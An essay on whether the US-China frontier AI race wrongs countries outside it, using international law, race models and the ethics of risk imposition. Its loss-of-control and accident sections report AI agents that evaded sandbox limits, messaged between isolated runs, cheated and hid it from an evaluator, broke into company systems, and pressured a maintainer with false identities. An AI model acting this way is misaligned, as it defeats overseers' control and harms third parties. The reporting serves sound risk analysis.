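# The legitimacy of imposing AI race risks on countries that do not take part

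## The race, the countries outside it and the three claims

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the effort to build their successors. At the end of 2026, companies in the United States and China do most of this work, and each side is trying to stay ahead of the other. Some of the dangers fall on people in countries outside the race. If the race wrongs those people, they might have a claim to stop it, to be heard before the racing powers go further, or to be compensated. A country could have one of these claims without the others.

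The United States leads the AI race, China is second and every other country is far behind. Lim Jong-in, a former cybersecurity adviser to South Korea's president, guessed in The Korea Times' *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity* (2026) that the United States holds 50 percent of the world's capacity to develop frontier models, China 40 percent and everyone else the remaining 10. His estimate is rough and, if anything, overstates China's share. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones and American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that pools many benchmarks into one score, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic has 65 points and China's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47, according to Tom's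 Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Lim's small share for everyone else is harder to dispute. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concluded that no middle power, meaning a state with real influence but far less than the United States or China, can match either of them by acting alone.

Countries with no frontier developer are still exposed to the risks of the race, because models and their effects cross borders. Most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, and a criminal can use a downloaded model to attack a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Shanghai. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers' worries about this. Middle powers also depend on foreign companies and governments for access to advanced models. In 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments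 and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users, though it later lifted the order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) describes governments that fear missing the benefits of advanced AI while bearing "the brunt of its harms". Vashistha (2026) objects in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has "little say".

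### Degrees of participation

A racing state is one whose government or companies compete to build frontier AI first. At present these are chiefly the United States and China, though there is some doubt about China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that American fear of a Chinese lead is based more on loose impressions than on measured capability. China can still be called a racing state because of what its companies do, without assuming that its government shares the US government's aims.

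South Korea wants to join the race and become the third AI power, but The Korea Times found it a distant third, with a gap that is getting harder to close. It also supplies memory chips that the leaders need. Taiwan manufactures advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their circuits. Kazakhstan, a country of about 21 million people, offers minerals, cheap electricity and land. Its government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the American chip designer Nvidia, for a "data center valley". Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, in June 2026, and three weeks later it became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, as Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) reported.

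Other countries mostly use the products. Spain comes close to being only a user, though it too hosts data centres. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) lists it among the leading users, along with Singapore, Norway and Ireland. Heavy use has little to do with racing. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1 percent of working-age people using AI, and the United States 21st, with 31.3 percent. The world figure was 17.8 percent. All these figures are scaled up from usage data on Microsoft's own platforms, and coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

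In countries like Chad, most homes have no electricity and few people could use a chatbot if they wanted to. A herder there earns nothing from chips and gets almost no benefit from the models, but he would lose as much as anyone in a worldwide catastrophe. Exposure to the worst outcomes hardly varies between countries, even though participation in the race varies enormously.

All of these countries except the United States and China are non-participating states, meaning they do not compete at the frontier, even if they use AI or supply parts for it. South Korea fits this group least well.

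### Wise, lawful, and whose decision

Critics of the AI race often conflate three claims: that it is unwise, that it is unlawful, and that those racing have no right to decide the matter for everyone else.

The argument about whether racing is wise concerns its consequences. Rendall and colleagues think that the United States could lose the race, that racing could start a war, and that humanity could lose control of the systems it builds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) by definition puts safety second to speed. They identify several independent routes to catastrophe, and a technical method for making AI systems do what their developers want would close only one of them. Others believe that a lead in AI decides everything else. ITWeb reported that Donald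 Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." Settling this dispute would not establish whether the United States and China were entitled to take these risks on Chad's behalf.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the legal complaint most fully in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together already oblige states to regulate AI that might threaten human survival. The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. Their argument depends heavily on whether precaution is a general principle of international law. Its exact scope is still disputed, as they acknowledge, and in the 1990s the United States told the World Trade Organization that precaution was more an approach than a principle.

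Legitimacy, the third matter, is the standing to make a decision that binds others or exposes them to risk. A decision can be wise and lawful without being legitimate. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better is enough to put someone in charge. A doctor's knowledge of nutrition, for example, gives her no right to decide what her patients eat. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies this point to hypothetical rule by superintelligent machines. The point applies equally to governments that claim to understand the race better than outsiders do.

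Joseph Raz's account of authority does make good judgment a source of legitimacy, but it does not fit the race. On this account, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. The racing powers issue no directives to Chad. They expose it to danger, which needs a different justification. People also apply Raz's test by looking at an authority's track record, and nobody has a track record with superintelligence.

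*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the concern that, past a certain stage, a single company or country would be making decisions that could affect all of humanity. Its preferred remedy is a US-led partnership of several democracies, which is supposed to face fewer such worries. That seems right, but even ten democracies would leave out most of the world. A public statement of late 2025, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes as a starting point, treats safety and public support as separate conditions. It asks for a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence, but does not specify which public.

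### A factory and a village

Suppose a factory stands upstream of a village that drinks from the river. The owner wants to switch to a cheaper solvent, stored in tanks that have a one in a thousand chance of bursting each year.

A risk imposition is an act that raises the chance of harm to someone else who has not chosen that risk. Filling those tanks is a risk imposition even if no tank ever bursts. The villagers have a claim if the owner owes something to them in particular, so that he wrongs them by withholding it. A newspaper reader in the capital may rightly think that storing the solvent is reckless, but the owner does not owe him clean water.

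The villagers could have a claim to a veto, a voice or redress. A veto would let them forbid the owner to use the solvent. A voice would let them require him to inform them, consult them and answer their objections before he decides, but he could still go ahead. Redress is what he owes them for harming them or exposing them to a risk, and it can take the form of money, repair, an apology or an end to the practice.

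Each claim has an obvious weakness. A veto lets one village close a factory that a whole district depends on, and a voice can be a formality. Redress comes too late for anyone the solvent has killed, and it would be impossible if the accident killed everybody.

The owner may also hold a valid permit from the town upstream, where the jobs are. The permit makes the solvent lawful under the town's rules, but it doesn't show that the town had the authority to decide for the village. And if a national border separates the factory from the village, there is no common government to settle the matter.

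### The duty of prevention

That last situation arose in the Columbia River valley. A Canadian company ran a zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the border, and its sulphur dioxide drifted into Washington State. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to submit the rest to three arbitrators. They awarded a further $78,000 in 1938, according to InforMEA, a portal for environmental law. Their final award, printed in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, when there is "clear and convincing" evidence of the injury. Canada had to answer for the smelter although a private company ran it. The arbitrators found no new damage since October 1937 but still imposed controls on the smelter because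 damage might otherwise recur.

Lawyers commonly trace the duty of prevention to this award. The duty requires a state to use due diligence, the care one can reasonably expect of a competent government, to keep activities under its control from causing significant harm in other states. A state that takes this care does not breach the duty even if harm occurs. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, set out the rules in its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The rules apply whether or not the two states share a border, and they cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. The articles had not become a treaty by 2015, according to the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015). The duty still binds states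 as customary law, which grows out of their settled practice. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole where the climate is concerned, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains.

It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier AI. The draft articles cover harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which fits a smelter or a reactor far better than software. An engineered virus would cause physical harm, but a person would have to make it with the model's help. Evidence is also a problem, because no instrument can measure the chance that a future model escapes control, whereas recorders along the Columbia could measure the sulphur dioxide.

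The arbitrators also discussed a Swiss dispute that involved only a risk of harm. The canton of Argovia had a shooting range that endangered its neighbour, Soleure. The Swiss federal court first stopped the shooting, then ruled that it could resume after Argovia had completed the improvements it was planning. The court rejected Soleure's demand that all danger be removed, because a canton need take no more precautions near a border than it takes in its interior. Applied to AI, this standard would forbid a racing state to take less care with foreigners than with its own citizens, but a state that is reckless with its own citizens would meet it easily.

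### Whose claim is it?

The United States brought the smelter case as a state, and the arbitrators treated it as "a single claim for damage to the national territory". They used the farmers' losses as a convenient scale for calculating what Canada owed. Some residents said that the fumes had damaged their health, but their government claimed no indemnity for this. An earlier commission had at least proposed that the US Treasury hold the $350,000 in trust for the people the fumes had harmed.

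A state can also act against its people's interests by objecting to a harm from outside. In a case the arbitrators relied on, the US state of Georgia sued to stop fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee. The Supreme Court said it was for Georgia to decide whether insisting on this did its own citizens more harm than good. That rule is sensible for a court that does not want to govern Georgia, but it does not help the citizens if Georgia decides wrongly.

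When the General Assembly sent its climate question to the International Court of Justice, it asked about the legal consequences for injured and vulnerable states and, separately, for "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations" (ELAW, *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, 2025).

The same distinction matters for AI because some governments have much more authority than others to speak for their people. Kazakhstan's government has sought to attract data centres and joined both blocs, and its president signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Perhaps most Kazakhs would approve, but their government faces little electoral competition and so has little need to find out. Afghanistan is a harder case because few states recognise the Taliban government, which excludes women from most of public life. If Afghan women have a claim against the racing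 powers, it can hardly depend on the Taliban pressing it.

If people's claims are the basic ones, the argument is hard to limit to foreigners. A farmer in Sichuan did not choose the race either, and he cannot vote out the government that backs it. An American can vote, but she has never had a direct vote on the race. If the exposure is wrong because people have no say in it, the farmer's complaint looks much like the Chadian herder's, and the border between them matters mainly because it determines which government, if any, will take up the complaint.

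## How the race passes risk to countries outside it

The race could harm people outside the racing states in four ways. An AI system could cause an accident, humans could lose control of one, a criminal or a hostile government could misuse one, or the racing states could go to war. Accidents and misuse already happen, mostly on a small scale. Nobody has yet permanently lost control of an AI system or fought a war over one, so concern about those two risks depends more on argument than on experience.

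### Accidents

An AI system under test can affect people outside the test if its developers connect it to the internet or fail to isolate it fully. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in 10 of 122 runs the agents also acted against real projects and people. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Programmers everywhere build on open-source code, so if the maintainer had agreed, the code could have reached banks or ministries in countries such as Nigeria or Peru. The institute found no harm. It had also switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for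 the products people use.

OpenAI's agents have probed dozens of institutions, including one in Australia, according to the Indian Express article *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley*. The immediate damage seems to have been limited, but the governments did not detect the agents on their own. A country with fewer security staff than Australia would be even less likely to notice, and might never learn that a foreign AI agent had caused a failure in its systems.

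### Loss of control

In September 2026, a panel of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly published a brief on a more serious incident. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, restrain or shut down an autonomous AI system.

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round the restrictions on their network access and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, recounts that no human directed the individual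 steps. The disclosed damage was small. Scientific American reported that the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. If the agents had altered those models, people in any country could have downloaded them.

Ordinary errors tend to become rarer as AI systems improve. The panel was more worried about misalignment, where a system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants. Better planning can make this worse by helping the system pursue the wrong goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's description of the incident as "a documented example" of this. Testing may also miss the problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish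 tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

This is good evidence that current safeguards can fail, but much weaker evidence that humans will permanently lose control. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it did not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, said experts still disagree about what one can extrapolate from the evidence, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

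Nobody knows how a severe loss of control would unfold, but distance from the countries in the race would offer little protection. A herder in Chad with no bank account for an AI system to empty could still die in an engineered epidemic, or go hungry if a collapse in trade cut off his grain.

### Misuse

Misuse is the best documented of the four. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds strong evidence of AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud, substantial actual harm and a rapid rise in incidents. Its counts come from a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The monitor relies on news reports, so some of the rise may come from greater press attention. Bengio and colleagues also consider scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited.

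Scammers can use AI to target people who do not use it, even in countries that do not use it, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Biological weapons are a less certain but much larger danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because company tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. In April 2026 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of scientists, warned that AI is lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology. This warning is a judgment about capability, and the evidence on fraud is much firmer. But an epidemic would cross borders even without the internet, and countries with few hospital beds would probably suffer most.

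### War between the racing states

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain how the race itself could start a war. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, perhaps including the ability to disable its enemies' nuclear weapons. If so, a rival that expects to lose has a reason to attack before the project is finished. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited, but the state under attack might escalate.

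This argument is conditional, because a rival would have no such motive if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or believed it could still win. The motive would also be much weaker if AI improved armies gradually, because other states would have time to catch up. Nobody has tested any of this. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the assumptions behind the race as a reason to race must also accept the danger of war, but they do not claim that those assumptions are true.

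Even a limited war would endanger countries outside the race. An attack on the American chip supply could hit Taiwan. Kazakhstan's planned data centres could become targets if either side came to rely on them. A large nuclear war would spread fallout across borders, and its smoke could cool the climate and ruin harvests far from the fighting, though scientists disagree about how severe the cooling and crop losses would be.

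### Why racing adds to the risk

AI could cause accidents or help criminals even if only one company in the world were developing it. The race increases these risks because developers who take more care are more likely to fall behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the standard model of this effect in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it.

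In the model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind losing to a safe rival, and at e = 1 it regards that as being as bad as a disaster.

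Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d and chooses a safety level of s. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d, so its expected payoff from overtaking is just under s − d. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. These payoffs are equal when s = d/e, so d/e (capped at 1) is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If enmity rises to 1, the chance rises to 70 percent. Nobody can measure the American lead on this scale, so these percentages are not forecasts. But the model explains why a close race between hostile rivals is more dangerous than a race with a comfortable leader.

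Racing can be each side's best move even when it leaves both worse off. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which each of two players is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players get 59 points each. If unsafe play carries a 40 percent risk of a disaster that wipes out a player's points, two unsafe players expect only about 41 points each. But an unsafe player facing a safe one expects about 73, while the safe player gets 5.4, so each does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does. Unsafe play by both is the only stable outcome in this game whenever the risk of disaster is below about 51 percent.

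Better safety research might not be enough to stop the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. Faster progress on safety makes it easier for both to slow down, but in the linear version of the model, racing remains a stable outcome even when safety research advances at almost the maximum speed of AI development.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, are more hopeful. In their model two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how bad they think the catastrophe would be, how large the leader's advantage is, how much the winner gains, and how uncertain they are that anyone can build superintelligence. There are four possible "worlds":

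- In Safe Harmony, both states fear catastrophe enough to pause.
- In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- In Trust, each will pause if it believes that the other will, but will race otherwise.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The 15 percent is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. The surveys asked about AI in general, so they don't measure how much of the danger comes from racing. Still, in the model, self-interest leads states to stop racing if they fear a catastrophe enough, which undermines the common view that self-interest always drives them to race.

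### The country that the models leave out

These models count payoffs only for the racers. Roussel and colleagues call catastrophe a "public cost", but they mean that it falls on both the developer and its rival. They include only two states because computing power and talent are so concentrated. That is a good reason not to model Brazil as a player, but it doesn't justify ignoring what happens to Brazil.

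A simplified version of their model can include Brazil. Suppose two equally capable states are competing for a prize worth 1, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races while its rival pauses is sure to finish first. Let C be the harm a catastrophe would do to each state. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause has an 85 percent chance of the prize and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, worth 0.85 − 0.15C. A state therefore does better by breaking the pause unless C is greater than about 2.3, meaning that it thinks catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good.

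Suppose that Brazil gets some benefit, b, from safe superintelligence, whoever builds it. It gets b if both states pause and 0.85b − 0.15C if either of them races. Brazil does better under the pause however small C is, because it has no chance of winning the prize. Its safety depends on whether the other two happen to fear catastrophe enough. They do in Safe Harmony, but in Trust Brazil's fate depends on diplomacy between two governments that Brazilians did not elect.

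Unlike Brazil, Taiwan might care so much about who wins that it would rather the United States raced than paused. Delay does no harm in this version of the model, but it might hurt countries waiting for medicines that advanced AI could help discover. These are for each country to weigh for itself, but in the models the racers have no reason to consult countries outside the race.

### The racer's sum and the world's sum

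Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. The risk from the race is an externality on a very large scale. Let p be the extra chance of catastrophe if a racer goes ahead. A racer that cares only about itself will go ahead if:

p × (its own loss) < its own gain

But the world as a whole should want it to go ahead only if:

p × (everyone's loss) < everyone's gain

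Suppose, for illustration, that the race adds one percentage point to the chance of human extinction. Nobody has a reliable estimate. There were about 8.2 billion people in 2025, so the added risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. About 3.5 million of these would be in the United States, 14 million in China and 64 million everywhere else. Nearly four-fifths of the expected deaths would therefore be in countries outside the race. These figures leave out everyone who would never be born.

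If the US government thinks winning is worth as much as saving 10 million American lives, and counts only American deaths, it will accept an added risk of everyone dying of up to about 2.9 percent. At 1 percent, for example, the expected American deaths are 3.5 million, which is less than 10 million. If nobody else gained anything, the world as a whole should refuse any added risk above about 0.12 percent. Between those two thresholds, the US government would be acting rationally by its own standard but against the interests of humanity. China would refuse the same gamble at 1 percent if it counted all its citizens equally, because it has four times as many people.

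The world's gain is harder to estimate. Much of what each racer hopes to win is an advantage over the other, which mostly cancels out when everyone's gains are added up. For example, if the United States avoids being dominated by China, China loses the chance to dominate. Benefits such as new medicines do not cancel out. About 60 million people die each year. If AI led to medicines that prevented a fifth of those deaths, and racing brought them forward by seven years, racing would save about 84 million lives, slightly more than the 82 million expected deaths.

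So the formula does not always rule out racing. But it should count only the benefit of getting AI sooner, since slower development could deliver the same medicines later. Even if the world as a whole gained on balance, some countries might not. A 1 percent chance of extinction means about 200,000 expected deaths in Chad, which would probably be among the last places to get the new medicines.

### "Someone else would build it anyway"

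Each racing state can argue that stopping would achieve nothing because its rival would carry on. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. The institute points out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after the 2025 public statement called for a prohibition.

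This argument concerns marginal contribution, the difference that one racer makes given what the others will do. For example, the added risk of extinction might be 1 percent if both states race, 0.8 percent if only one does and zero if neither does. If the United States then stops and China continues, the risk falls by only 0.2 percentage points. The argument is therefore right that one state's withdrawal would remove only a small part of the risk. But 0.2 points is still about 16 million expected deaths, some 13 million of them outside the two racing states.

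A better version of the argument is that a careful state might lower the total risk by staying ahead of a less careful one that would otherwise win. This could be true. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader can be careful only because it has a lead, and a second racer that closes the gap forces it to cut safety, however careful the second racer is. Each side will also be tempted to think of itself as the careful one.

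The prediction that the rival would carry on is also less reliable than it looks, because each state's behaviour affects the other's. In the Trust world, each state would stop if it expected the other to stop. If both are racing, each can truthfully say that its rival is racing, but its own racing is part of the reason.

The argument does not excuse the two states together. In the example above, each state can say it is responsible for only 16 million expected deaths, or about 33 million between them. Together they cause 82 million, so nobody would be answerable for the other 49 million. If either state alone would create the whole 1 percent risk, each could say that it made no difference, and nobody would be responsible for any of the expected deaths. Derek Parfit gives a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would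 have killed him. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

For now, the two states also cannot argue that a third state would take their place if they paused, because every other country is too far behind. Other states might catch up eventually, so a lasting pause would have to include them.

The remaining excuse is that neither state can end the danger by itself. That might justify continuing while the rival refuses to stop, but it does not justify refusing to stop together. A state that relies on this excuse should offer its rival a deal with mutual inspections. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, since the same data centres can serve both. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World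 leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that in September 2026 Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A narrower bargain with China would still be possible, and until the United States has seriously sought one, it cannot say that China leaves it no choice.

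## When exposing someone to a risk wrongs them

Suppose the United States and China keep racing to build AI, nothing goes wrong, and a herder in Chad lives out his life without learning how likely a disaster was. It isn't obvious that anyone has wronged him. Philosophers call a risk that never turns into harm a pure risk, and they disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with imposing one.

Maheshwari and Nyholm's *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022) retells a stock case in which a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend for fun. The gun does not fire and the friend never finds out. Nearly everyone thinks the man wronged him. But if people had a right against every risk that others impose, nobody could drive, because even a careful driver slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, since such a right would forbid nearly everything.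 If people had a right only against harm, driving would be permissible, but so would the roulette whenever the gun did not fire.

An obvious solution is to limit the right to risks above a certain probability. Robert Nozick explained in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why defenders of natural rights have trouble setting such a threshold. They hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so they recognise no minimum size of harm and have no principled way to choose a minimum probability. Other people propose thresholds anyway. Hansson (2004) reports in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that most proposals ignore risks of death below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and that hardly any set the limit above 1 in 10,000. He is describing what people accept, which may differ from what they ought to accept. Sune Holm argues in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem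 of Paralysis* that the problem looks fatal to any such right until somebody can justify a particular threshold.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, tries to draw the line by whether the harm would be a normal result of the act or would need a special explanation, rather than by how probable it is. If a careful driver kills a pedestrian, people look for a cause, such as failed brakes. If a revolver with one bullet fires, nobody needs an explanation, even if it has a thousand chambers. For the AI race, the answer depends on whether losing control of a superintelligent system would be a freak event or a normal result of building something people cannot reliably steer. Experts disagree about that, so Smith's test does not settle the matter.

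### The test case

A single case makes the theories easier to compare. Suppose the added extinction risk is again one percentage point, and that in return Chad gets some new medicines, though late, which save 20,000 of its roughly 20 million people. Without being asked, the herder takes on a 1 in 100 chance of being killed in exchange for a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved. These figures are invented, but 1 percent is a large risk by everyday standards. Road accidents kill about 15 in every 100,000 people a year worldwide, so an average person would need more than 60 years on the roads to face the same risk.

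### Adding up gains and losses

Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it is and add up the results for everyone. They count a risk as acceptable if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. This avoids paralysis because it allows driving, which does more good than harm. It still rules out the roulette, because a moment's amusement is not worth a one in six chance of a death.

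Comparing expected deaths works best for decisions that come up many times. In Hansson's example, if a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, then about 100 more people will die each year without the rule. The method is a much less reliable guide to a single rare event, and no later decision could offset an extinction.

The method also ignores who gains and who loses. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only available repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Venting would kill ten people on average and the repair would kill 0.9, so the method favours sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to do this, because it would be unfair to him.

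On the illustrative figures used earlier, racing would bring forward medicines that save 84 million lives, against 82 million expected deaths from extinction. Someone who only adds up lives saved and lost would let the race go ahead in the test case, but would stop it if the medicines saved 80 million lives. Chad's expected net loss of 180,000 lives is the same either way and is too small to change the decision, which depends on the gains in other countries.

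Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers releasing a model with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. The expected toll would be about 8,000 people, but he doubts that this alone proves the release wrong, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to strange conclusions. One percent is not a tiny probability, though. Häggström asks whether you would let a taxi driver jump an opening bridge with your family in the car to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in it. The AI race offers larger benefits than five saved minutes, but most of them go to people other than the herder.

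### A right with a price

Nozick wanted to uphold rights without stopping all risky activity. He considered three rules for an act that might violate someone's rights. A community could forbid it, allow it if the person who does it compensates those he harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk, whether or not he harms them.

Compensation has advantages over prohibition. Drivers cannot negotiate beforehand with every pedestrian they might hit, but they can buy insurance to compensate the people they injure. Nozick still thought a community should forbid some acts even if the victims would be fully compensated. If anyone could break your arm as long as he paid for it, you would live in fear, and paying the people with broken arms would do nothing for everyone else who was afraid. The problem with compensating everyone at risk is that each driver would owe a tiny sum to every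 person he passed.

Paying only the people harmed is impossible in the test case, because nobody would be alive to pay or be paid. Nozick thought that people who could not afford to pay if the worst happened could be stopped from doing risky things. No government could afford to pay for an extinction. He added that a community may owe something to the people it stops. If it forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, for example, it should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. But he had in mind ordinary activities that nearly everyone else remains free to do, unlike building superintelligence.

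That leaves prohibition or payment in advance to everyone at risk. Nobody has paid the herder, so he has a complaint on Nozick's approach.

Madeleine Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair, which would limit the role of payment. Her principle fits the AI race well, since the race could cause harm of that kind. But nobody can repair a death on the road either, so the principle also seems to need a probability threshold if it is to allow driving.

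### Losing safe options

Nozick's approach still leaves unclear what the man with the revolver took from his friend. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that the man took away safe options. A person can lose such options without noticing. For example, someone who hides a trap in a field deprives others of the option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever goes near it. Oberdiek follows Joseph Raz in thinking that people need enough acceptable options to live autonomous lives.

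In 2013, a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objected that it is only a metaphor to say that risk "limits" someone's options, as Oberdiek's earlier work does. Kenneth Simons, reviewing the book for Jotwell, illustrates the problem with a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. The patient is in much more danger, but none of his choices is more dangerous than the others. He would be upset that he might die, not that he had fewer safe options.

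The herder is in the same position as the patient with the sponge. Whether he moves to the city, sells his cattle or stays where he is, the added risk is 1 percent. Saying that he has lost all his perfectly safe options is just another way of saying that he is more likely to die.

Maheshwari (2021) rejects the idea that risk is itself a loss of well-being or autonomy. She thinks a pure risk harms someone only through its effects, such as distress. A herder who has never heard of superintelligence feels no distress about it. If Maheshwari is right, the race does not harm him unless a catastrophe happens, though it might still wrong him. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Thomas Rowe also disputes Oberdiek's account.

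Oberdiek separately argues that a risk is permissible if nobody, considering what he personally stands to gain and lose, could reasonably reject the principle that allows it. Amish farmers seem able to reject the principle that allows driving, because they don't drive but could still be hit by a car. According to Simons, Oberdiek replies that they benefit from being allowed to do other things that are about as risky. That may be true of the Amish, who keep horses and light fires, but Chad does nothing that could kill everyone on Earth. The herder can therefore reject a principle that allows risks of that size without giving up anything he does himself.

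### Being at someone's mercy

Maheshwari and Nyholm think the other theories miss what victims often complain about. In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of Google's self-driving cars. One of the cars had nearly hit one couple's ten-year-old son. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. Companies had moved their tests to Arizona partly to avoid California's stricter rules, and nobody was required to consult the neighbourhood.

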